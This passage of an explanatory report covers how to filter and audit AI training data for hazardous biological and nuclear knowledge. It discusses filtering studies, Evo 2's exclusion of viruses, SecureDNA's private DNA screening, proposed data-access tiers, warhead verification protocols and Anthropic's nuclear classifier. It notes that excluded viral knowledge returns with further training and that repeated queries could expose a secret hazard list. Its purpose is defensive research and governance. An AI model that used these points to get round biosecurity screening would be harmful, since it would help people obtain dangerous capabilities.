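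The breadth of the filter probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues deleted more than 8% of their web data, most of it outside their target, so they may have removed much of the general virology that a model could use to work out the targeted material. Wei's "very specific" filter would have left that general virology in place. O'Brien's team also trained a model with a narrower filter, which removed only 0.94% of web documents, but left it out of the published comparison. Because that model is public, another group could test whether the large number of false positives contributed to the result.

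The tests also measured different things. WMDP tests knowledge of facts, while companies worry about whether a model can help someone carry out a project. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents and fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. Practical help with biology draws on both facts and general skills, such as reasoning and finding mistakes, and a model can learn those skills from harmless text.

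The best available evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, even though larger models might be better at working out missing facts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found this trend when they removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model is small by commercial standards, so the trend may not continue. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines whether it holds for models of proteins.

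How much these disagreements matter depends on the kind of model. Filtering may add little for a company that monitors its users, but even a modest reduction in knowledge may be worthwhile for an open-weight model, because anyone can remove its refusals.

### Training methods that tolerate missed documents

If a long, harmless article contains one hazardous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either delete the article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in each document, then either left those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a blank.

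They measured the effect by comparing the computing power the filtered model had used with what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, the unfiltered version would need about 1/7,000 as much. Deleting whole documents had a smaller effect, with the unfiltered version needing about 1/30 as much. They also found that a poor classifier could still work well if they lowered its threshold and trained the model with enough computing power. However, medicine is a much larger subject than biological weapons, and its vocabulary may be easier to recognise.

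Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, took a different approach, which limits the damage from documents that a classifier misses. They reserved a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and trained the model as follows:

| Label | What the document changes |
|---|---|
| Unwanted | Only the reserved part |
| Clearly harmless | Only the rest of the model, with the reserved part switched off |
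| Uncertain | The whole model |

After training, the developers set every number in the reserved part of the model to zero. The method still works when some unwanted documents are not labelled, because the reserved part soon specialises in the unwanted subject. Unlabelled documents on that subject then mostly change that part too, so zeroing it removes most of what the model learned from them.

To measure this, the team trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the team switched off the reserved part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled text. With this method, a classifier with 80% recall was therefore as effective as an ordinary filter with about 99.9% recall.

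This is an easy case because Spanish and English share few words. Dangerous virology is harder to separate because it uses most of the same words as ordinary virology. The team's second, more realistic experiment removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's imperfect subject labels. At the same level of general ability, the model knew less biology than one trained without the biology articles, and less than one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well. The method needed about 5% more computing.

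Shilov and colleagues tested only small models, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not what the models could do. They also expect that their models, like models trained on filtered data, could use dangerous information that a user supplied. Anthropic has since tested a related method, GRAM, which keeps sensitive knowledge in removable modules. GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

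The two papers seem to conflict on how model size affects filtering. Shilov and colleagues cite the finding that about 250 planted documents can affect models of very different sizes, and infer that larger models need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found that filters worked better on larger models. Both could be right, since the planted documents all trained one simple behavior, while medical text contains many separate facts. An auditor should not assume that the same filter recall will have the same effect on models of different sizes.

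### What developers disclose and what an outsider can check

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained in detail what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it evaluated the result. In a typical case, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI name the filter they reused but do not give its recall. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive", which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

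The *Deep Ignorance* filter is easier to check because the team released its data, models and code. Another group could read a random sample of the 375 million web documents that the keyword stage did not flag. A sample of 20,000 should contain about four target documents if recall was 98%, and about 50 if it was 80%. At a minute per document, the reading would take around 330 hours, far less than a similar test for abuse images would need. The readers would have to know enough biology to recognise a target document, and they should not publish a list of the ones they find.

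An auditor of a commercial model usually has no access to the training data and has to test the model instead. A low score on biology questions is weak evidence of filtering, because the model may be refusing to answer, as gpt-oss did. If the weights are public, the auditor can train the model to stop refusing and then see how quickly it learns the missing subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model whose knowledge of biology had been suppressed after training recovered it within 13 million tokens of biology text, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million. Rapid recovery would therefore suggest that the developer suppressed the knowledge after training rather than filtering it out of the data, although the auditor would need similar models for comparison.

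A developer could also let an auditor test the filter without revealing any training data. The auditor would send documents labelled by experts, including papers, lectures, forum posts and translations, and the developer would return the filter's decision on each. This would measure recall on the auditor's documents. To estimate recall on the training data, the developer would also have to let someone read a random sample of what the filter had kept.

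## Viral sequences withheld from Evo 2, and screening against a secret list

DNA sequences are easier to filter than prose because public databases usually record which organism each sequence came from, while a prose filter has to judge what each document is about. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Later tests found that the model still held some information about those viruses, and that its predictions improved quickly with further training. Companies that make DNA to order also have to check for dangerous sequences, and one of their systems, SecureDNA, can compare an order with a list of hazards that its users cannot read.

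### Exclusion by label

DNA is a string of four chemical letters (A, C, G and T). People can't tell which organism a sequence came from by reading it, but a database entry normally has a label that places the organism on the tree of life. For example, the label for the gut bacterium *E. coli* runs from the domain Bacteria through six narrower groups to the species. A developer can remove a whole branch by deleting every entry whose label includes it, without needing a classifier or a threshold.

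Evo 2 predicts DNA one letter at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained the largest version on 9.3 trillion letters. The data came from bacteria, animals, plants and other organisms, and from viruses that infect bacteria. The team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, because it planned to publish the model, code and training data and did not want to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

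The team tested the effect in three ways. The first used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a sequence. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the letter that actually comes at position i, then over N letters

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

The first test measured perplexity, which would be 1 for a perfect model and 4 for one that gave all four letters equal odds. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses. In the second test, its predictions of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. In the third, the team tried to make the model produce such proteins, and the results were effectively random.

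These tests do not compare Evo 2 with a copy trained on the viruses, so they cannot show how much of the weakness came from the exclusion. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence from ESM3, a protein model. Leaving viral proteins out of its training data made it noticeably worse on tests about viruses.

### What remained and what returned

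Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, checked whether the exclusion would hold against someone who downloaded Evo 2 and modified it. Their test, BioRiskEval, has three parts:

- predicting the sequences of viruses found in humans, from a collection of 10.2 million;
- predicting how mutations affect a virus, compared with 16 sets of laboratory measurements;
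- predicting how deadly strains of influenza are in mice, from 369 records.

The researchers tested a smaller version of Evo 2 both as released and after further training. They also examined the model's internal activity, which can contain information missing from its output. The scores below are correlations with laboratory results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Test | Score |
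|---|---|
| Mutation effects, from the released model's output | 0.03 |
| Mutation effects, from its output after further training | 0.16 |
| Mutation effects, from the released model's internal activity | 0.16 |
| Deadliness in mice, from the released model's internal activity | up to 0.46 |

Both scores on mutation effects were 0.16, close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. The exclusion had therefore weakened Evo 2's output but left useful information inside the model.

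But all the scores for mutation effects are low. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranking of mutations, so matching the unfiltered model was not a demanding standard. The 0.46 is the best result from many layers of the model and covers only one kind of virus. Wei and colleagues also applied the same method to an ordinary language model not trained on DNA sequences. From the margins they report, it would have scored about 0.10 on mutations and 0.26 on deadliness. Some of the signal must therefore come from simple patterns that a model can pick up without learning any genetics.

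In the sequence test, Evo 2 was briefly trained on the close relatives of a virus and then predicted the virus about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Training on more distant relatives helped much less, lowering perplexity by about 20% in one case and not significantly in another.

Text filtering held up better in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered language models resisted long retraining. But the two studies measured different abilities, and Wei and colleagues tested only one model. They say Evo 2's abilities with viruses are still too limited to exploit easily.

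### Exclusion as one layer of protection

Brixi and colleagues warned that further training could get around the exclusion. They still argued that a fully open model should not come with the ability to design human viruses. Someone who wants that ability has to find suitable data and know how to use it, and would still need to turn a design into physical DNA.

The exclusion also left many of the model's medical uses intact. For example, Evo 2 still performed well at predicting which mutations in human genes cause disease. Researchers who develop vaccines or study viral outbreaks lose more, because the model performs poorly on the viruses they work on.

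The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance the data points that enable only risky predictions. It says the main option is to exclude large swaths of data, as Evo 2's developers did.

In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the BioRiskEval results, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call filtering "a useful first step" and recommend combining it with other safeguards. One such safeguard is controlling who can use a model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes checking each user's identity and purpose, and setting tiers of access based on a tool's risk. Managed access would not help with Evo 2, because anyone can already download it.

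### What an auditor could check

Evo 2's training data is unusually easy to audit. People had downloaded it more than 48,000 times by the model's first anniversary, according to *Evo 2*, a progress report from the Arc Institute, which helped build the model. An auditor could check the dataset for matches with public viral genomes. Most developers are less open, and *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, notes that outsiders cannot easily evaluate proprietary or state-controlled datasets.

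Excluding viruses by label misses viral sequences that are not labeled. About 854 billion letters of Evo 2's data came from samples of seawater, animal guts and other places where DNA from many organisms is mixed together. Brixi and colleagues describe filtering these fragments by length, gene content and duplication, but do not mention a search for viruses. If one letter in a million came from an excluded virus, the total would be 854,000 letters, enough for about 85 genomes of 10,000 letters each.

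Animal genomes also contain the remains of viruses that infected distant ancestors. These remains make up about 8% of human DNA, but a "human" label doesn't indicate their presence. Most are old and damaged, so a model may learn little about modern viruses from them, but an auditor searching for viral sequences would find many of them.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that public databases include many inaccurate or ambiguous labels. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a related problem when they checked the scientific literature on about 740 viruses. Earlier labels gave only the host in which each virus had been found. The check raised the share known to infect humans from 14.9% to 19.0% (Reddy, Schneider and colleagues, 2026, *An improved dataset for predicting mammal infecting viruses from genetic sequence information*). A developer who used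 the old labels to exclude human viruses would have left about a fifth of them in the training data. Evo 2's broader rule is safer because it also excludes viruses known only from bats.

Software cannot reliably replace missing labels. When Reddy and colleagues trained several models to recognise human viruses from their genomes, their average AUROC was 0.78 on a random split of the data. It fell to 0.50, no better than chance, when every test virus came from a family absent from the training data.

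The BioRiskEval results suggest that deleting a single species achieves little if its close relatives stay in the dataset, so an auditor should check how large a taxonomic group the developer removed. Evo 2's developers removed nearly everything closely related to human viruses, yet the model's internal activity still held some information about those viruses. That information could have come from viral fragments that the exclusion missed, or from general rules about proteins that apply to viruses as well as to animals and bacteria. The BioRiskEval results do not distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, even a perfect exclusion would leave some of this information in the model.

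### How SecureDNA checks an order

An auditor can search openly for published viral genomes, but a list of the most dangerous sequences and their possible variants could help an attacker. Companies that make synthetic DNA have the same difficulty when they check orders for hazards, and their customers often want to keep their own designs secret. The members of one industry group, who screen orders voluntarily, account for an estimated 80% of the world's production.

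*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that hides both the order and the list. It looks for exact matches to short stretches of sequence, called windows. Each window is 30 or 42 DNA letters long, or 20 amino acids (the building blocks of the protein that the DNA would produce). An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 overlapping windows of 30 letters.

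To build the list, the developers split the sequences of known hazards into windows and added predicted variants that might work the same way. They then removed windows that also occur in harmless organisms, to avoid false alarms. The list covers export-controlled pathogens and toxins, and all known viruses that cause illness in humans.

An ordinary hash list, like the ones Amazon and LAION used for images, would not keep these windows secret. A photograph is practically impossible to guess, but a window of 30 letters has only 4³⁰ possible values, about a billion billion. A thousand computers, each hashing a billion values a second, could try them all in about two weeks. An attacker could finish much sooner by trying only sequences found in nature.

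SecureDNA therefore uses a hash that nobody can compute without a secret key, which a separate group of key servers holds. A check has five steps:

1. The DNA maker's computer cuts the order into windows and converts each one into a number.
2. It disguises each number with a random value and sends the result to the key servers.
3. The key servers apply the secret key to the disguised number and send it back.
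4. The maker's computer removes the disguise, which leaves the keyed hash of the window, and sends this hash to a database.
5. The database looks for the hash in its table of hashed hazards and replies that the order is accepted, needs attention or is denied.

A common way to do this is to raise numbers to powers. Let h be the number for a window, b the random value and k the key. The maker sends hᵇ, the key servers return (hᵇ)ᵏ, and the maker removes b to get hᵏ.

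A small example shows how the maker removes the disguise. Let h = 3, b = 5 and k = 4, and after each step keep only the remainder on division by 23. The maker computes 3⁵ and sends the result, 13. The key servers compute 13⁴ and return 18. The maker then raises 18 to the power 9, which undoes the power 5 in this arithmetic, and gets 12. That is the same as 3⁴, so the maker has the keyed hash without learning the key, and the key servers never received the 3. A real system uses numbers so large that nobody can work backwards to the key.

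If a single server held the key, anyone who broke into it could test guesses freely. SecureDNA therefore splits the key among several servers, so that the calculation requires, for example, any three of five. It also replaces the pieces of the key regularly and limits how many windows a user can check. The database holds only hashes, so its operators cannot read the list, but they do learn the length of an order and which of its windows match.

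The design lets scientists add a newly discovered threat without telling the database's operators what it is, but the 2024 prototype covered only publicly known hazards. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found weaknesses in how parts of the system confirm one another's identity, so some of the system's guarantees depend on ordinary internet encryption.

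### Published error rates

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter DNA pieces that customers had already ordered, totaling 67 million letters. It flagged 0.91% of the genes and would have denied 0.41%. The team investigated the flagged genes and found no random false alarms, because every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. Some of the customers who ordered these genes were probably doing legitimate research on the related viruses, so a correct match could still be a harmless order.

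That test could not measure recall because nobody searched the accepted orders for missed hazards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured recall in a test of six screening tools, including SecureDNA. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 999 fragments, each 200 letters long, about half of them hazardous. The tools missed between 0.2% and 4.8% of the hazardous fragments and wrongly flagged between 0% and 3.3% of the harmless ones. The published results do not identify which tool produced which result.

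Many of the errors were disagreements about definitions. Just over half of the false alarms involved a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives. Other disputes concerned genes that help a pathogen survive but also occur in harmless bacteria. NIST chose hazardous fragments it believed were unique to regulated organisms, so recall may be lower on less clear-cut material.

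NIST offers DNA makers a monthly test with 200 hazardous sequences, 200 harmless ones and 600 that do not count toward the score. As of July 2026, the median recall was 96.75%, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. To pass, a company needs recall above 95% and overall accuracy above 75%, so it could wrongly flag more than 40% of the harmless sequences and still pass. Missing a hazard is a worse mistake than a false alarm for a company that can ask the customer about an order.

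AI design tools create another problem by rewriting a protein so that it no longer resembles the original. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that, after updates, screening tools caught an average of 97% of the rewritten versions judged most likely to work.

### From DNA orders to training data

SecureDNA could in principle check a model's training data, but several things would have to change. The amount of data is the easiest problem to solve. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of server hardware could screen several trillion letters a year, so Evo 2's 8.8 trillion would take perhaps two or three years, or less with more servers. The developer would also need about 1,000 processor cores for three months to prepare the windows.

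False alarms would be more common in total. Finding none in 67 million letters is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 22 million, by the rule of three. At that rate, Evo 2's dataset could produce about 400,000 false alarms. The real number might be much lower, because SecureDNA's developers had already removed windows that also occur in harmless sequences in public databases, the source of much of Evo 2's data. A developer who only wanted to delete the matches could accept either number.

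The limit on queries would be a bigger obstacle. An audit would have to check huge numbers of sequences, and the limit exists to stop people from discovering the list that way. If the system identified every match, the developer could learn much of what was on the list. It could instead return only the number of matches, but then the developer would not know what to delete. LAION had a similar problem when it removed links to abuse images, and hid them among millions of other deletions.

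The list would also need to match what Evo 2's developers excluded, which was viruses of all eukaryotes. SecureDNA instead concentrates on hazards to people and regulated threats to animals and plants. An auditor would need a rule for viral remains in animal genomes, such as ignoring an entry unless many of its windows match the same modern virus.

SecureDNA's database returns a signed, dated receipt that records how many windows it checked and which version of the list it used. In an audit, a developer with a closed dataset could show this receipt to a regulator. But the receipt doesn't prove that the developer submitted all of its training data, because SecureDNA's designers assumed that a DNA maker wants to avoid producing hazards.

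### Proposals for restricted tiers of data

If developers can retrain a model on the viruses they left out, another approach is to control the data itself. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it. Each level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
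| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registered access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How animal viruses spread between species or avoid detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening before access, and the strictest monitoring |

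In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. The plan would also bar them from exporting a model trained on highly hazardous data. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more cautiously, as support for data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. A version of the proposal appeared in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026).

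The controls would apply only to new data. Wei and colleagues built their collection of 10.2 million viral sequences from a public database, and nobody can recall the copies people already have. The proposal could still matter for detailed measurements of what particular mutations do, which are expensive to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues assume models need such measurements to become dangerous. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive, and that the tiers would need revising if this approach works broadly.

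Supporters of open science worry that access controls would delay research in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, suggests that the tiers might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and resist antibodies. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That addresses part of the concern, but researchers need data most urgently in the first weeks, when officials may not yet agree that an outbreak is significant.

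Ordinary delays could also hinder research. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the US can take months to decide, and scientists have called some decisions arbitrary. They propose guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to an independent body. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive, so they want Congress to fund one that small laboratories could use. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or researchers could get the data elsewhere.

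Restricting data might benefit open science in some ways. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release models more freely if the data needed to make them dangerous were hard to obtain. Controlled access can also make data easier to use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, recommends it partly because American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems.

Under the tiers, access logs could show auditors which restricted datasets a developer had used, which is often impossible to establish today. But outsiders, who can now download and search Evo 2's training data, would need permission to examine a dataset in the upper tiers.

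## Nuclear secrets: tests that reveal only a verdict

Past treaties between the US and Russia limited deployed nuclear weapons by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would need inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Otherwise a country could hand over fakes for dismantling and keep the real ones. A detailed measurement of the warhead's radiation would confirm that it is real, but would also reveal its design. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that show only whether the object is genuine. Auditors of training data need a similar test when the data, or the list of what to look for, is secret.

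### Information barriers

An *information barrier* is an automatic device that measures the radiation, analyses it internally and shows only a pass or a fail. Some barriers check a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once both sides agree on the limits, the owner knows exactly which fakes would pass.

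Other barriers compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that the inspector already trusts. The template can be simple. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, built a system that compares just 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020).

Both sides have to trust the device. The owner needs to know that it leaks nothing, and the inspector needs to know that it has no hidden switch that turns a fail into a pass. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) states that no system had satisfied both sides after thirty years of research. Kütt and Glaser's prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern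 one, and its designers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. The prototype detected small differences between radioactive test sources in two to three minutes.

### The zero-knowledge protocol

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a test that never records the secret measurement. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

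Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the principle. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares two buckets and says that each already holds 100 marbles minus that number. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both and doesn't learn how many the cups held. If the cups differ and she has prepared the buckets to hide this, Bob has an even chance of choosing the pairing that exposes her. Her chance of getting through ten rounds undetected is one in 1,024.

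The warhead version uses a beam of neutrons instead of marbles. The buckets are tubes of liquid droplets in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describe the procedure, which in outline has six steps:

1. The inspector selects a reference warhead, for example from a deployed missile. The owner presents the object to be tested, and both go into sealed containers.
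2. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces which angles and detector positions to measure.
4. In private, the owner works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position. The owner then preloads two sets of detectors with the complement, the number needed to reach the agreed total.
5. The inspector chooses which set to use on the reference and which on the test object.
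6. The beam adds its bubbles, and the inspector counts the totals.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a fake contains a lighter metal in one place:

| Detector position | Bubbles from a genuine warhead | Secret preload | Total if genuine | Total if fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the heavy metal | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Near the edge | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outside the object | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

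The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine warhead gives a flat result, which the inspector could have predicted without making the measurement.

Random variation in the counts could reveal the design. A count of 300 typically varies by about 17 (its square root) and a count of 900 by about 30. If the preloads were exact, an inspector who repeated the test could work out the hidden counts from how much the totals varied. The owner also uses a neutron source to preload the detectors, so that the preloads vary in the same random way. The variances add up to 700 + 300 = 1,000 in the first row and 100 + 900 = 1,000 in the third, so every total varies by about 32.

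Glaser and his colleagues simulated the test on an object with rings of tungsten and on a fake with lead in place of the tungsten. With the threshold set to fail 5% of genuine objects, readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99% of the time. Inspectors would retest any object that failed.

### The physical demonstration

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method with real neutrons and seven detectors. Blocks of aluminium and steel under a metal hood stood in for the warhead. The matching object gave a flat result. The team then tested four fakes:

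- the same blocks in mirror image;
- an extra steel block;
- a missing steel block;
- an aluminium block in place of a steel one.

The first three stood out clearly. The fourth gave a result that a genuine object would produce about once in 77 tests, so the team suggested repeating the test or using a stricter criterion. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it is better evidence for the principle than for any particular error rate for warheads.

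Philippe and colleagues also calculated how often a cheat would succeed. Suppose an owner presents nine fakes and one genuine reference, with nine preloads made for the fakes and one for the reference. The inspector assigns the preloads at random, and has a one in ten chance of giving every object the preload that suits it. If a mismatched test still passes 10% of the time, the owner escapes with probability

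1/10 + 9/10 × 0.1 = 19%

Each repetition lowers this.

### What the inspector must still trust

A panel at Sandia reviewed the proposal in September 2014 and concluded that it leaves the problem of authenticating a warhead to be solved by other means (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, 2015). The test shows only that objects match, so if the reference is an empty container, other empty containers will pass. The inspector needs some other reason to trust the reference, such as having seen it come off a missile, and has to keep track of it between inspections.

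A failed test can also leak secrets. If the beam never came on, the inspector would read the preloads directly, and they reveal as much as an image of the warhead would. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, notes that small errors in alignment could leak a little each time. Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, which would expose part of the preload. The physicist John Finney told *Physics World* that the leak was a "nice twist" because it discourages owners from cheating, but an honest owner with a faulty neutron source would lose secrets too. One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector cannot tell which position each detector came from.

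Later designs require less trust from either side. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an experiment that places a filter of secret composition in the beam with the object. The inspector can infer only an upper limit on how much nuclear material the object contains, and a thicker filter makes that limit too loose to be useful. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes detectors that the inspector can supply, with a unique optical pattern that would show if the owner had swapped them.

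### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, announced a classifier that detects conversations about building nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not share everything it knows about weapons, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

NNSA staff first spent a year in a secure environment testing what Anthropic's Claude models would reveal. They then wrote a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it low enough in secrecy to share with the company. Anthropic built the classifier from the list. To test it, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning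 AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures reveal the make-up of the test. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, all the errors were missed harmful prompts, so

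h × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962

h = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 = 73%

Only about 81 of the 300 prompts would have been harmless. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms among them is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to 3.7%. The detection rate may also be somewhat inflated. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier, and Anthropic does not say whether it kept a separate set for the final test.

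Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real conversations, where it did flag some harmless discussions of nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as talk about current events. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but has not published its detection rate or false positive rate on that traffic.

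Even good results on conversations would not show how well the classifier finds dangerous documents in training data. A conversation offers evidence of what a person is trying to do, while an auditor of documents needs to know whether the text contains correct technical details that a model could learn. Histories of the Manhattan Project, reactor textbooks and a usable weapon design share much of their vocabulary. If a scrape contained a million documents on harmless nuclear subjects, at a false positive rate of 3.7% the classifier would flag 37,000 of them, with no surrounding conversations to help sort them out. Artificial test documents can also mislead. In Anthropic's experiment on filtering training data, the method that scored best on such documents made the filter worse.

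Some documents may also be dangerous because of a secret fact that neither the unclassified list nor the test prompts could safely mention. Only cleared reviewers could find out how often the classifier misses such documents. They could take a random sample of the dataset to a secure site, label it, run the classifier on it and publish only the error rates, because the labels are sensitive.

### Running a secret check on private data

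The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda recommends that people trying to verify limits on AI study the long history of nuclear verification (Panda, 2026, *Trust, but P(verify)*). The warhead protocol cannot be applied directly to a dataset, because it tests whether two objects are the same. A dataset auditor wants to know whether something is absent, and has no trusted clean dataset to compare with. But the auditor can still design the audit so that it reveals only a verdict.

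One way is to use a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor whose memory the computer's owner cannot read. The developer first publishes a hash of the dataset, which fixes its contents without revealing them. The dataset and the auditor's program then enter the enclave in encrypted form. The program screens the data and releases only an agreed result, such as the number of flagged documents, along with the hash of the data it read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program that produced the result.

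This need not take much computation. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the program is a classifier with 100 million parameters that needs two operations per parameter for each token. That comes to 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 560 hours on one processor doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The enclave adds some overhead, but a few dozen processors could finish in about a day.

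The signed statement shows that a particular program ran on a particular dataset, but not that the program works well. A classifier that misses every document in Russian would produce an equally valid signature, just as a row of empty containers would pass the warhead test. The auditor still has to measure the program's recall, and could do so by planting documents for it to process in the same run. Unlike a failed warhead test, this check need not leak anything, because the program can report only the share of planted documents it caught.

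Both sides also have to trust the chip. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. A government that doubts a simple radiation detector is unlikely to put classified criteria in a company's data centre. A jointly guarded computer with no outside connections would be safer but harder to arrange.

Another method is *private set intersection*. Two parties who each hold a secret list learn which items their lists share, or only how many, without seeing the rest of each other's lists. SecureDNA's check of DNA orders against a hidden list works on similar principles. For an audit, a government could list fingerprints of its classified documents, and the developer could list fingerprints of the documents in its dataset. If one processor core can disguise 10,000 fingerprints a second, a billion would take about 28 hours. To catch edited copies, the two parties would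 have to fingerprint overlapping passages instead of whole documents, though this would still miss paraphrases. With 1,000 passages per document, the work would take about three years on one core, and the developer would have to send about 32 terabytes.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal what is on the list if the developer can run enough tests. Suppose a dataset of a billion documents contains one match. The developer could find it in 30 tests by repeatedly halving the dataset and testing which half contains the match. An auditor should therefore record the dataset's hash beforehand, so that the developer can't swap in a different one, and allow very few tests. If the dataset fails, the auditor could give the developer a list of documents to delete that mixes the matches with many harmless ones, as LAION did with its links.

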